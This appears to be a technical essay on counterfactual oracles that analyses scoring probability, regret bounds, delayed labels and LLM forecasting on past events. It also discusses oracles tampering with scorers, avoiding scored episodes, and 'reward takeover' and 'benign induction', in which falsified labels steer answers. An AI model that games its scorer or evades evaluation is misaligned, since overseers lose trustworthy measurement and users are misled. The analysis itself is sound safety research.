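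The company oracle's risk of misbehaving on unrelated subjects is limited because its users keep asking the same kind of question and a random share of those questions is scored. None of the fine-tuning studies tests whether training on true outcomes leads a forecaster to tamper with its scorer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in a cyberattack seemed focused mainly on how their evaluation's scorer worked, but that finding is about agents that act through computer tools, not oracles of this design.

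The internal methods are more promising for Dai's problem, since they can reveal differences between models that give the same answers. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes predicted misalignment before their tests of the model's answers detected it. But they knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for and had misaligned models for comparison. An oracle that would alter a record to match its forecast need not have a malicious character, and its designers may have no such model to compare it with.

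## Few scored episodes: slow learning and noisy estimates

The expected number of scored episodes after T episodes is pT, so a small p makes them scarce. Collecting 1,000 labels takes about 100,000 episodes if p is 1%, and about 100 million if p is 0.001%, the value Christiano used as an illustration in *Human in counterfactual loop*.

A bank that asks ten questions a day would need 27 years to collect 1,000 labels if 1% of the questions were scored, and 27,000 years if 0.001% were. Christiano's figure of 0.001% makes more sense for the machines he had in mind. At that rate, a trading system that makes a million decisions a day would collect 1,000 human judgements in 100 days. He also suggested that one person could oversee thousands of machines.

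The number of labels also varies by chance. In 100,000 episodes at p = 1%, it will usually be between 940 and 1,060, and this variation hardly matters. The variation matters more early on, because there is a 37% chance that the first 100 episodes produce no labels.

How much the oracle can learn from 1,000 labels depends on the task. Suppose every company has the same 10% chance of collapse and the oracle forecasts the average of the labels so far. After 100 labels its forecast is typically off by 3 percentage points, and after 1,000 by about 1 point. If it has to learn a separate rate for each of 100 kinds of company, it has only ten of the 1,000 labels for each kind, and the typical error is over 9 points.

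The network in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment had an easier task because each fictional company always earned the same profit after an erasure, so a single label gave the exact answer for that company. Even so, the markers on the graph of the network's progress are 500 erasures apart, and at p = 1% the oracle would have to answer 50,000 questions to get from one marker to the next.

### Label-efficient prediction

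Label-efficient prediction, a branch of learning theory, studies forecasters that rarely see the correct answer. A forecaster guesses the next item in a sequence and learns the true item only if it requests it, which it may do a limited number of times. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, attribute the problem to Helmbold and Panizza.

The theory compares the forecaster with a fixed list of K forecasting rules, called experts. For the company oracle, each rule might be a formula that turns a company's accounts into a chance of collapse. Every forecast has a loss between 0 and 1. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any single rule.

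Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, describe a simple method that works for any sequence of outcomes. Each rule starts with a weight of 1. In every episode, the forecaster picks a rule at random, with chances in proportion to the weights, and uses its forecast. It then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability p. After heads it sees the label and multiplies each rule's weight by

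e^(−η · loss / p)

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. After tails the weights stay the same. With n labels expected in T episodes and the best choice of η, the expected regret is at most

T · √(2 · ln K / n)

The bound includes the factor T because regret adds up over all episodes, including those without a label. The natural logarithm of K grows slowly, so going from 100 rules to 10,000 only doubles it. The number of labels, n, is under a square root, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels. Dividing by T gives a bound on the average regret per episode, which depends on n but not on T, so Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi compare n to the sample size in a statistical study.

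For 100 rules, 100,000 episodes and 1,000 labels, the bound is about 9,600, or 0.096 per episode. With a label in every episode, it would be 960. Half of the 9,600 comes from starting without knowing which rule is best, and half from noise in the updates. A larger η reduces the first part and increases the second. At the value of η that minimizes the bound, a loss of 1 in a scored episode lowers a rule's weight by about 9%.

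In the company example, an honest forecast of 10% loses 0.09, so an average regret of 0.096 would more than double the loss. The guarantee for a single run is even weaker, since it only keeps the regret below about 70,000 with 95% probability, and the total loss cannot exceed 100,000.

These figures are pessimistic because the theory assumes nothing about how the outcomes are generated. When every company has the same constant chance of collapse, the oracle that averages its labels has an expected excess loss of 0.09/n per question. After 1,000 labels that is 0.00009, about a thousandth of the bound.

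In the worst case, however, no method can do much better. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that with two possible answers, for any forecaster, some sequence of outcomes leads to an expected regret of at least 0.14 · T/√n. Their proof uses a coin that lands heads slightly more or slightly less than half the time. With 1,000 labels, the coin's chance of heads is either 50.8% or 49.2%, and any forecaster will mistake one coin for the other at least 28% of the time. Over 100,000 episodes, this leads to a regret of about 440, while the upper bound for two rules is about 3,700.

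The theory fits erasure well in one respect, which is that the environment fixes each outcome before the forecaster answers, so the current answer cannot affect it. Outcomes may still depend on earlier answers, such as when last week's forecast continues to influence investors. But regret only compares rules on the outcomes that occurred, so it doesn't count the harm if earlier forecasts made more companies collapse.

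#### Fewer labels in easier cases

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show that the average regret can fall to zero if the number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of episodes. A constant p makes labels grow in proportion to T, which eventually yields far more than this, so designers could lower p over time. However, regret is measured against the best fixed rule, which doesn't adapt to changes such as a recession.

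The same number of labels gives lower regret when losses vary little. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) replaces one factor of T under the square root with the variation in the best rule's losses, which is the sum of their squared distances from their average. In the company example, an honest forecast's loss has a variance of 0.0576, so this would cut the regret to roughly a quarter, ignoring constants. But the proof requires the number of labels to be large relative to the square of the number of rules. With 100 rules and p at 1%, the company oracle would have to answer hundreds of billions of questions before the theorem applied. A second method in the paper has no such requirement, but it uses the sum of the variation in all the rules' losses, which is larger than T with 100 noisy rules.

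### Variance and weighting

The method above divides each observed loss by p. The reason is that a designer who wants to estimate the average loss over all episodes sees only a fraction p of them. If L is the loss in an episode, the designer can record L/p when the coin flip results in erasure and 0 otherwise. The average of these records is correct in expectation, because p · (L/p) = L. Their variance is

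Var(I_E · L / p) = 𝔼(L²)/p − (𝔼(L))²

Suppose the loss is exactly 1 in every episode. At p = 1%, the designer records 100 in one episode out of a hundred on average and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. After 100,000 episodes, the estimate is still typically off by about 3%, only because the number of erasures varies.

When p is constant, the designer can avoid this noise by averaging the losses in scored episodes without weights. In the example, every observed loss is 1, so the average is exactly 1. Dropping the weights helps less when the losses vary. An honest forecast of 10% has a loss of 0.01 if the company survives and 0.81 if it collapses. After 100,000 episodes at p = 1%, the typical error in the estimated average is 0.0081 with weights and 0.0076 without.

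Mitra and Gopalan instead reduce the noise by subtracting a running estimate of the average loss before dividing by p, then adding it back afterwards. If that estimate equals the true average, the variance falls to Var(L)/p, which is 0 for a constant loss. Since the forecaster hasn't seen most past losses, it estimates their average from a small random sample that it keeps updating.

Weights can also disrupt training. Suppose an oracle moves its forecast 1% of the way towards each new label. If a programmer multiplies each step by 1/p = 100, the forecast moves all the way to the label, so it becomes 100% after every collapse and 0% after every survival. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's method avoids this because its learning rate η is small enough to compensate. When p is constant, the weight only rescales the learning rate, so the programmer can leave it out.

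Weights are needed when p differs by question and the model has to compromise between questions. Suppose half the questions concern small firms, which collapse 16% of the time, and half concern large firms, which collapse 4% of the time. A missing forecast about a large firm does more harm, so the designers set p at 2% for small firms and 0.2% for large ones. If the model gives one answer for both, that answer should be 10%. Without weights it will be about 15%, because ten times as many labels come from small firms.

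Weighting each small-firm label by 50 and each large-firm label by 500 corrects this, but it also adds noise because a few large-firm labels now strongly influence the answer. In 100,000 episodes the designers would collect about 1,100 labels, but these would estimate an average only as precisely as about 364 equally weighted labels. A model that can answer separately for small and large firms doesn't need the weights, because p doesn't change the best answer within a group.

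### Catching rare failures

How long a rare kind of bad answer is likely to escape the scorer depends on p. After k bad answers, the chance that at least one has fallen in a scored episode is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each episode is held out and scored with probability p, the chance that at least one bad answer has been scored reaches 95% after about 3/p bad answers. That is about 300 bad answers at p = 1%, nearly all of which people will have read, and about 300,000 at p = 0.001%.

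If one answer in 10,000 is bad, it takes about 3 million questions to produce 300 bad answers. A service that answers a million questions a day reaches that number in three days, while the bank, with ten questions a day, needs about 800 years. Random scoring is therefore useful for detecting bad answers from a busy service, but almost useless when people consult a forecaster only occasionally.

A clean record is weak evidence when few episodes are scored. If 1,000 of 100,000 episodes are scored and none contains a bad answer, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the 99,000 episodes that people read would contain about 300 bad answers.

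The scorer also has to recognise bad answers. This is easy for an answer that is wrong whatever happens, such as a forecast of 400%. But if a forecast gives a company a 5% chance of collapse when the true chance is 10%, one outcome can't reveal the error, because both survival and collapse are consistent with a 5% chance. Telling the two rates apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 290 scored forecasts of this kind, and so about 29,000 questions at p = 1%.

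### The best scoring probability

A higher p gives the oracle more labels but leaves users with fewer answers. Let v be the value of an answer that users lose to an erasure. If n of T episodes are scored, they lose n · v. Suppose also that after n scored episodes the oracle's remaining excess error costs users C/n per answer. Over T answers this adds up to C · T/n, and the total cost is

n · v + C · T / n

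Setting the slope with respect to n to zero gives v = C · T/n², so the best number of scored episodes and the best scoring probability are

n* = √(C · T / v)

p* = n*/T = √(C / (v · T))

The oracle that averages its labels has an excess error of 0.09/n. If each unit of squared error costs the bank $10,000, a forecast that is 10 percentage points off costs $100, and C is $900. If a missing forecast costs $90 and the bank will ask 100,000 questions, n* is 1,000 and p* is 1%. Missing forecasts then cost a total of $90,000 and excess error costs another $90,000, which makes $180,000. At p = 0.1% or p = 10%, the total would be $909,000.

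The best p falls as the number of questions grows. With four times as many questions, the bank needs only twice as many labels, so p halves. The best p is also inversely proportional to the square root of v. If a missing forecast about a large firm does 100 times as much harm as one about a small firm, p for the large firm should be a tenth as high, as in the example with 2% and 0.2%.

When conditions change, T should count only the questions the bank asks before old labels lose their value. If conditions change every 10,000 questions, n* falls to 316 per period and p* rises to 3.2%.

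The formula assumes that every answer has the error that remains after all n labels have arrived, but an oracle that learns while people use it makes larger errors at first. Summing the error after each successive label raises the best constant p in this example to about 2.7% and the total cost to about $525,000. The bank could instead hide the first 1,000 answers and publish the rest, which would cost only about $179,000. But then no later live episode would be scored, so the scores would not reflect a later recession or a new kind of failure. A sensible compromise is to start with a high p and lower it to a permanent minimum.

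The best p also depends heavily on how fast the oracle learns. If its error fell only as fast as the worst-case bound for 100 rules guarantees, the best p at the same prices would be about 66%, and users would lose two answers out of three. Designers rarely know C in advance, so they would have to estimate it from the first few hundred labels. The calculation leaves out the value of catching rare failures, which is another reason to choose a higher p than the formula gives.

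### Reading answers from a barely trained oracle

Trazzi's worry that an untrained oracle might produce a harmful message by chance depends on p, the probability that an episode is held out. He had in mind a p small enough to be comparable to the chance of producing such a message at random. On average, people read (1 − p)/p answers for each label the oracle receives. By the time it has 1,000 labels, they will have read about 99,000 answers if p is 1%, and nearly 100 million if p is 0.001%.

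For random text, even 100 million is far too few. There are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, and only a tiny fraction of them could persuade anyone. If p were close to that fraction, the oracle would never receive a label, so it would be useless before it became dangerous. Trazzi later agreed that he saw no pressure in training towards such messages.

The worry is stronger for short answers, because a random one can easily be harmful. Suppose an untrained oracle picks a whole percentage at random. Its forecasts average 50%, and if investors react as in the company example, the average chance of collapse rises to 52.5%. Of the first 99 companies whose forecasts they read, about 52 would collapse, compared with 18 if the forecast were always 10% and 10 if nobody read any forecast. This harm would occur without any pressure from training. But investors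 would probably give little weight to an oracle without a track record, unless a trusted institution had endorsed it.

Trazzi accepted Dai's remedy of training the oracle before use, but that requires suitable old data. If none exists, the designers can set p to 1 at the start, so that nobody reads the oracle's answers until it has learned from, say, 1,000 labels. This would cost the bank $90,000, the same as 1,000 erasures at any other time.

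### Getting by with fewer live labels

#### Pretraining

Old records can supply thousands of labels before the oracle goes into use, and no one has to go without an answer to provide them. Using them also preserves the guarantee from random selection.

Pretraining weakens the case for collecting live labels. If the bank has 1,000 old labels that are as good as live ones, the formula for n* gives zero scored episodes. That would be right if conditions never changed. But suppose the old labels have a collapse rate of 10% and a recession raises the true rate to 30%. An oracle that averages all its labels equally will still forecast only 20% after 1,000 live labels, which take 100,000 questions to collect at p = 1%. An oracle that averages only its last 200 labels would replace them all within about 20,000 questions, but its forecasts would typically be off by about 3 percentage points through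 chance alone.

#### Many questions per erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal to put several questions under one erasure yields more labels per erasure but doesn't change the share of answers that users lose. A bank that asks about 100 companies at once gets 100 labels per erasure but also loses 100 answers. The designers can get more labels without losing more useful answers by adding questions whose answers nobody needs. They can also ask questions faster, since when an answer is read, the next episode can start as soon as that one ends.

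Labels from the same week tend to be similar, since a bad week for one company is often bad for others. If the outcomes of 100 companies have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their 100 labels estimate the average chance of collapse only about as precisely as nine independent labels would.

The guarantee still holds for each question, because the shared coin flip is independent of all of them. But bad answers in the same batch are now either all caught or all missed. At p = 1%, the chance of catching at least one of 300 bad answers is 95% if they fall in separate episodes, but only 3% if they fall in three batches of 100.

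#### Related data

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano expected a sophisticated system to need very few direct observations of its overseer. A system that hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes" can infer that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, even if no training example contains a dropped box. A weak system can't make such inferences and might have to consult its overseer regularly, though many similar systems could share the labels, which would keep the labeling effort per system low.

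The company oracle could similarly learn from bond prices or from another bank's scored episodes. As with old records, this affects only what the oracle learns. Designers would lose the guarantee if they also used such data to measure its performance, because questions about another bank's customers are not a random sample of this bank's questions.

#### Letting the system choose when to ask

Picking questions with a random coin uses many labels on questions that teach the oracle nothing. If all the forecasting rules give the same answer, for example, the label is no help in telling which rule is better. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) let the forecaster vary its chance of asking for a label from round to round. When one rule is strictly better than the others, the number of labels grows roughly as the square root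 of the number of rounds. Going from 100,000 questions to 10 million then requires about ten times as many labels, compared with a hundred times as many under a constant p. In the paper's simulations, with 50,000 rounds and 225 rules, regret was only slightly higher than with every label. These results are consistent with the lower bound of 0.14 · T/√n, which also holds for forecasters that choose their own questions, because that bound concerns the hardest sequences.

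All these results concern average or total losses, which can stay low even when one mistake is disastrous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreparable mistake, the average loss from these mistakes is only 0.0001, but the chance of getting through 100,000 answers without one is about 1 in 22,000. They therefore multiply together each round's chance of avoiding catastrophe instead of adding up losses.

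In their model, the system can either act on an input or ask a mentor, who shows what to do. The system never observes how risky its actions were, but it can apply what it learns from one input to similar ones. If a doctor says it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot in the same place is probably safe too. Their algorithm uses an ordinary online learner for familiar inputs and asks for help with unfamiliar ones.

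They first prove that, in general, a system that asks the mentor in a share of rounds that falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class simple enough for a standard online learner to learn, both the share of rounds with questions and the total regret compared with the mentor can go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

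This helps with rare failures, because the system asks before it acts on an unfamiliar case. But the result requires someone who knows what to do, such as Christiano's overseer. The company oracle has no equivalent, because nobody knows yet whether the company will collapse. It can only request a scored episode, which hides the doubtful forecast from investors but doesn't provide a better one.

Where a mentor exists, asking before acting can also reduce regret. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies queries that reveal the best action in time for the system to take it. With 100 possible actions and 100,000 rounds, its bound on regret is about 920 at 10,000 queries, compared with about 6,100 from the usual square-root part of the bound. At 1,000 queries, the bound does not improve. Christiano's system would benefit only if it consulted its overseer often and waited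 for the reply before acting, but he allowed the reply to arrive long after the decision.

Letting the oracle choose which questions are scored breaks the guarantee from random selection. The scored episodes would consist mostly of unfamiliar questions, so they would be poor evidence of the oracle's accuracy on familiar ones. The oracle could also perform badly on questions it didn't choose, and no scored episode would show it. An oracle that maximised its reward might never choose to be scored, since read episodes give the highest reward under −(F − o)².

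Designers can get both kinds of label by scoring the questions the system requests and also flipping a random coin for every question, including those the system has picked. Suppose the coin has p = 1% and the system requests scoring for another 1% of questions. After 100,000 questions, the oracle has about 2,000 labels to learn from. The designers measure performance using only the roughly 1,000 labels selected by the coin. That measurement has the same guarantee as before, but twice as many answers are missing.

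## Answers that can be checked only later

The oracle cannot learn from a scored episode until the scorer has an outcome to compare with the hidden answer. This takes a week for a question about next week's share price, but can take up to ten years for a question about whether a company will survive the decade. Some questions never get an outcome.

### Which questions a scorer can settle

Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the counterfactual oracle to questions that people can specify fully. For their question about a medical treatment, doctors must also try the treatment after an erasure. Without that trial, the oracle has no incentive to answer well, even when people will read the answer.

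Missing trials can also lead the oracle to learn wrong answers. Suppose the treatment cures 60% of patients, but doctors try it after only one erasure in five, and the scorer enters "no cure" for the other four. The oracle learns to answer the average label, which is 0.2 · 60% = 12%. Dropping the untried cases solves this only if doctors choose whom to treat at random. If they choose the healthiest fifth, and the treatment cures 80% of them, the oracle learns to answer 80%.

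| How the question resolves | Example | What the scorer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | Will the share price be above $50 next Friday? | A published price |
| Late | Will the company still exist in ten years? | A register that still exists then |
| Only if someone acts | Will this treatment cure the patient? | A commitment to try it after an erasure |
| By human judgement | Should the bank approve this payment? | A person who gives a verdict without seeing the answer |
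| Never | Would the company have survived under another chief executive? | A label that nobody can supply |

Some questions resolve early for one answer and late for the other. If the question is whether a company will collapse within a year, a collapse settles it at once, but survival can be confirmed only at the end of the year. A training program that used each label as soon as it was available would train the oracle only on collapses in the first year, and the oracle would learn to forecast a 100% chance of collapse. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related bias in testing language models on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, by keeping only test questions whose original closing date had passed. An oracle's scorer can similarly hold back every label until the year is over.

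Even questions about the next day often lack an outcome when the scorer looks for it. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks language models about the next day's events and looks up the results the following evening. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable result, because the source was slow or the event had moved to another date. The system discards these questions. This is harmless if the delay is unrelated to the outcome, but if failing companies file their accounts late, it would make collapse look rarer than it is.

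### How the wait slows learning

Suppose someone asks one question a day about an event a year ahead, and p is 1%. That makes 3,650 questions over ten years, but only the 3,285 from the first nine years have an outcome by the end. The oracle therefore gets about 33 labels, compared with 36 or 37 if outcomes were immediate. The delay reduces the number of labels only slightly, but each one arrives a year after its question. The first erasure happens after 100 days on average, so the oracle has no feedback until about day 465.

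Suppose a recession lasts exactly one year and raises the annual chance of collapse from 10% to 30%. An oracle that follows its labels will be furthest from the truth at the start and end of the recession. On the first day, the right forecast for the year ahead is 30%, but the oracle's forecast will be too low because the labels arriving that day cover the previous year, in which 10% of companies collapsed. On the last day, the right forecast is 10% again, but the oracle's forecast will be too high because the arriving labels show a collapse rate of 30%. If a bank asks ten questions a day, people will read about 3,600 forecasts before the first label from a forecast made during the recession arrives.

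No training method can make learning from labels faster than this. The oracle can find warning signs sooner in the background data that comes with each question, but only if it has learned from earlier labels what such data means.

In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how label delay affects image classifiers that keep learning from a changing stream of pictures. On one large set of photographs, accuracy fell from 20.2% without delay to 11.7% when labels came 100 steps late. About half of the loss came from the first ten steps of delay, and going from 50 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by only another 1.1 percentage points. More computation recovered only part of the loss. The team also tried 12 existing methods that learn from the newer, unlabelled pictures, and none did better than training on the late labels with the same amount of computation.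 Their own method, which trains on old labelled pictures that resemble the newest unlabelled ones, did better. The company oracle could similarly train on labels from an earlier recession when the latest accounts resemble the accounts from that time, provided it has been in use long enough to have such labels.

### Delay in the regret bounds

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay multiplies the regret when outcomes can follow any sequence (the adversarial setting), but only adds to it when outcomes are independent draws from a fixed probability distribution.

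In the adversarial setting, suppose that a learner without delay has a regret of at most f(n) after n rounds. If every label arrives τ rounds late, the bound becomes

(τ + 1) · f(n / (τ + 1))

The method behind this formula runs τ + 1 separate copies of the learner in turn. With one question a day and a wait of 365 days, there are 366 copies. Each copy receives the label for its previous forecast before it makes the next one, so it learns as if there were no delay. But it learns from only one question in 366. If f(n) grows with the square root of n, the total regret is √366, or about 19, times as large as without delay.

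Joulani and colleagues trace the method for constant delays to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), who also proved that it is the best possible if the learner eventually sees every outcome in full. The worst sequence for the learner changes only once every τ + 1 rounds, so each label describes conditions that have just ended. Joulani and colleagues extended the method to varying delays and to learners that see only part of the outcome. The number of copies is then one more than the largest number of labels outstanding at any time.

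This reduces the number of copies a counterfactual oracle needs, because an episode whose answer is read never produces a label and so keeps no copy waiting. In the example, about four labels are outstanding on average, and the maximum over ten years would typically be about eight. Nine copies are enough, so the factor for delay falls from 19 to about 3. This is no real gain, since the factor falls only because the oracle gets fewer labels, which itself raises the regret.

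In the random setting, the bound is

𝔼(regret with delay) ≤ 𝔼(regret without delay) + Σ_i Δ_i · 𝔼(G_i)

where Δ_i is the average cost of giving answer i instead of the best answer, and G_i is the largest number of labels outstanding for answer i. The order of the labels doesn't matter, because a label from last year is as informative as one from yesterday. Suppose an oracle starts by forecasting 50% for companies that have a constant 10% chance of collapse. Each forecast then costs 0.16 more than necessary, so an extra year of waiting with one question a day costs about 58 in total. The oracle pays this once, however long people go on using it.

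Real conditions lie between these settings, since they change but not arbitrarily. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, compare the learner with a target that can move. Their bound on regret grows as

√(d · T · (P + 1))

where d is the longest delay in rounds, T is the number of rounds and P is the total distance the target moves. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case. Delay and change multiply each other here, so a long wait costs most when conditions are unstable. If labels arrive in the order in which people asked the questions, the average delay can take the place of the longest one. An oracle that answers both one-week and ten-year questions breaks that order.

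Newer results refine these bounds. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (October 2026) bounds the regret over any stretch of time, such as a single recession. The main term depends on the delays within that stretch, and labels still outstanding from before it add only a smaller term. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits the regret into the regret the learner would have had without delay and a term that grows with how far its predictions drift while labels are outstanding. Delay therefore adds less regret for a learner that changes its forecasts slowly, but such a learner also takes longer to respond to a recession.

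The bound also depends on the shape of the penalty. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that adapts to this shape without knowing it in advance. For general penalties, its bound grows as the square root of the sum of the number of rounds and the total delay. For strongly curved penalties, such as the squared difference, it grows at most as the largest number of outstanding labels times the logarithm of the number of rounds. With a million questions and 365 labels outstanding, and ignoring constants, the bound is about 19,000 for general penalties and 5,000 for strongly curved ones.

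### Isolation and the record

A long wait makes it harder to keep the hidden answer isolated. If there is a 0.1% chance each week that a hidden answer leaks, a one-week question is nearly safe, but the chance of a leak over a year is about 5%. In the company example, if 5% of hidden forecasts reached investors straight away, the oracle would settle at about 10.4% instead of 10%. That error is small, but preventing other forms of influence can make the oracle less useful. If users stop reading all forecasts after an erasure until the label arrives, they go without forecasts about 78% of the time for a daily question with a one-year horizon.

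A long wait also makes the record less reliable. Y is the label that the scorer records and F, as before, is what happened. Training moves the oracle towards 𝔼(Y | E), which equals 𝔼(F | E) only if the record is right on average. Suppose the company register has a 2% chance of closing each year, and the scorer counts a missing company as a collapse. A company with a 10% chance of collapse in the next year then gets a forecast of 11.8%. A company with a 40% chance of collapse over ten years gets a forecast of about 51%, because the register has an 18% chance of closing in that time.

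### Reward takeover

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai described two cases in which somebody deliberately falsifies the label. In the first, which he called "reward takeover", the oracle predicts that a hostile agent will control its training data or its reward when the label is due. The agent could be an AI with harmful goals or an unfriendly government, and it may already exist or arise later. An oracle that predicts its labels accurately then gives the answer that the agent will record, which may serve the agent at the user's expense.

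Let q be the chance that the agent controls the label and w the value it would enter. If control doesn't depend on the company's fate, the answer with the lowest expected penalty is

(1 − q) · 𝔼(F | E) + q · w

With q at 1% and w at 100%, the company oracle forecasts 10.9% instead of 10%. The influence on a numerical forecast is proportional to q. An answer in words can be much more vulnerable. Suppose the oracle scores 1 for matching the recorded text exactly and −1 otherwise, and a thousand honest texts are equally likely. Each honest text has a probability of about 0.1%, while the agent's text has a probability of 1%, so the oracle does best by giving the agent's text.

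Nobody reads the answer in a scored episode, so the agent gains from falsifying the label only when people read other answers. False labels train the oracle to give the agent's answers to later users, which requires no foresight from the oracle. In Dai's version, the oracle foresees the takeover and gives the agent's answer before it happens. An agent that arises only later would then have to falsify labels for the sake of what people would have read if the episode had not been scored. That makes Dai's version less likely, though a party that already exists could announce its intentions.

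The risk of reward takeover depends heavily on how long the label takes to arrive. If the chance of a takeover is 1% a year, the chance of one before the label arrives is about 0.02% for a label due in a week and 26% for one due in 30 years. Whoever seizes the source also gains control of every outstanding label. For the bank with ten questions a day and p at 1%, about 36 labels are usually outstanding if the horizon is a year, and less than one if it is a week. Shorter horizons don't help if the hostile party already controls the source.

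### Benign induction

In the second case, "benign induction", the oracle might conclude that Earth is probably a simulation, or a zoo that aliens maintain, and that the aliens will change its training signal at a specific point. Dai allowed that such a belief might be correct in some sense. If the aliens run many copies of Earth with the same history, the oracle can't tell a copy from the original, so it gives the same answer on both. On the copies, the aliens alter the label to match the answer they want. Nobody alters the label on the real Earth, but people there may read the answer and act on it, and in Dai's example the aliens then take over the world.

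The formula for reward takeover also applies here, with q as the probability the oracle assigns to being on a copy where the aliens alter this particular label. A longer wait need not increase q, because the aliens can choose a question in advance and change its label when the answer is scored, whether after a week or ten years. Short horizons therefore give little protection against the first answer shaped by this belief, which people would read 99 times out of 100 at p = 1%. They help more afterwards, because each unaltered label counts against the belief that the aliens would alter it, and short horizons provide this evidence sooner. The oracle could still believe that the aliens will intervene later.

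Erasure makes the label independent of the oracle's answer, but that doesn't prevent either case, because the label is false whatever the oracle answers. The early form of reward takeover and all of benign induction also require an oracle that reasons about where its labels come from, which a small network that estimates the chance of collapse from accounts doesn't do. Dai presented both as problems for predictors in general, but he thought they made it "wrong or misleading" for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs "both safe and useful".

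### Proxies and human verdicts

Designers can shorten the wait by asking about something that happens sooner. If the daily question is whether a company will collapse within a month rather than a year, the first label arrives around day 130 instead of day 465. But a company with a 10% chance of collapse in a year has only about a 0.9% chance in a month. Over ten years, the 36 labels from one-month questions would include 0.3 collapses on average, compared with 3.3 among the 33 labels from one-year questions. A more common event that tends to precede collapse, such as a missed loan payment, would be a better proxy.

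Random selection guarantees the oracle's accuracy only on the proxy. A treatment may lower blood pressure within a month without lengthening anyone's life, and a record of accurate blood-pressure forecasts would not show this. Somebody still has to establish the link between the proxy and the long-term outcome with long-term data.

Human verdicts also avoid the wait, because people can judge a case before its outcome is known. Christiano's overseer can take a long time to reach a verdict, and he noted in *Human in counterfactual loop* that this would even allow a democracy to serve as the overseer, apart from "a few practical issues". He also proposed testing such systems by recording the context of some decisions, having people deliberate on them at length, and checking whether the machine or a person in a hurry better predicts their conclusions.

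Within a week of each erasure, the bank could ask a panel of analysts to judge the company's ten-year prospects. The oracle would then learn to predict the panel's judgment. If the analysts put the chance of collapse at 20% and the true chance is 40%, the oracle learns to answer 20%. Analysts who wait two years before judging will know more, but the oracle then has to wait two years for feedback.

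### Language models trained on past events

A third substitute is to ask about past events that the model doesn't know about. The label is available at once, and the model's answer cannot influence it. Language models suit this method because their training text ends at a certain date. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used 9,800 Polymarket questions that resolved between July and mid-December 2024 for training, and 2,300 that resolved later for testing.

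Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 computer-generated ones. They reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. On 1,265 later questions, combining seven of the trained model's forecasts gave a score of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the market's prices scored 0.151. The team showed the model each question only once, in chronological order. Repeated training on questions whose outcomes the model had already seen led to severe overfitting, in which it "learns the future".

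*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used 7,076 training questions about events 7 to 90 days ahead. The best model scored 0.165 on 965 further questions, down from 0.186 before training. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so forecasting 28.5% for every question would have scored about 0.204. The paper also compared five proper scoring rules, which all have the same best answer in theory. After training, however, the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies ranged from 0.043 to 0.095 across the rules. Most of the comparison used one training run per rule, so part of this range may be chance.

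Two later projects changed the scale or the source of evidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) drew 52,183 training questions from news articles and supplied only evidence dated more than 30 days before each question's resolution date. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions to train a model to search for its own evidence. The model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. If the score is calculated as in Turtel and colleagues' 2025 paper, this is a weak result, because answering 50% to every question would have scored slightly better, at 0.25.

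#### Leaks from the future

The method works only if the outcome stays hidden from the model, and it can leak in several ways. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may already be in the text a model was originally trained on, and that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. Search tools can also leak the outcome, since a page from before the cutoff date may contain later additions. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) puts a filter between the model and the web to block such material. *TEMPO* (2026) instead trains the model with a penalty for evidence dated after the cutoff.

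Small leaks matter because the differences between models are also small. In a note of October 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* reports eight cases (0.8%) in which market prices in its news summaries were genuine leaks. If leaks completely gave away the outcomes of 0.8% of questions, a score of 0.25 could fall by 0.002. That equals the difference between the two models' scores in *Do Your Own Research*, although a leak to both models would not necessarily favour either.

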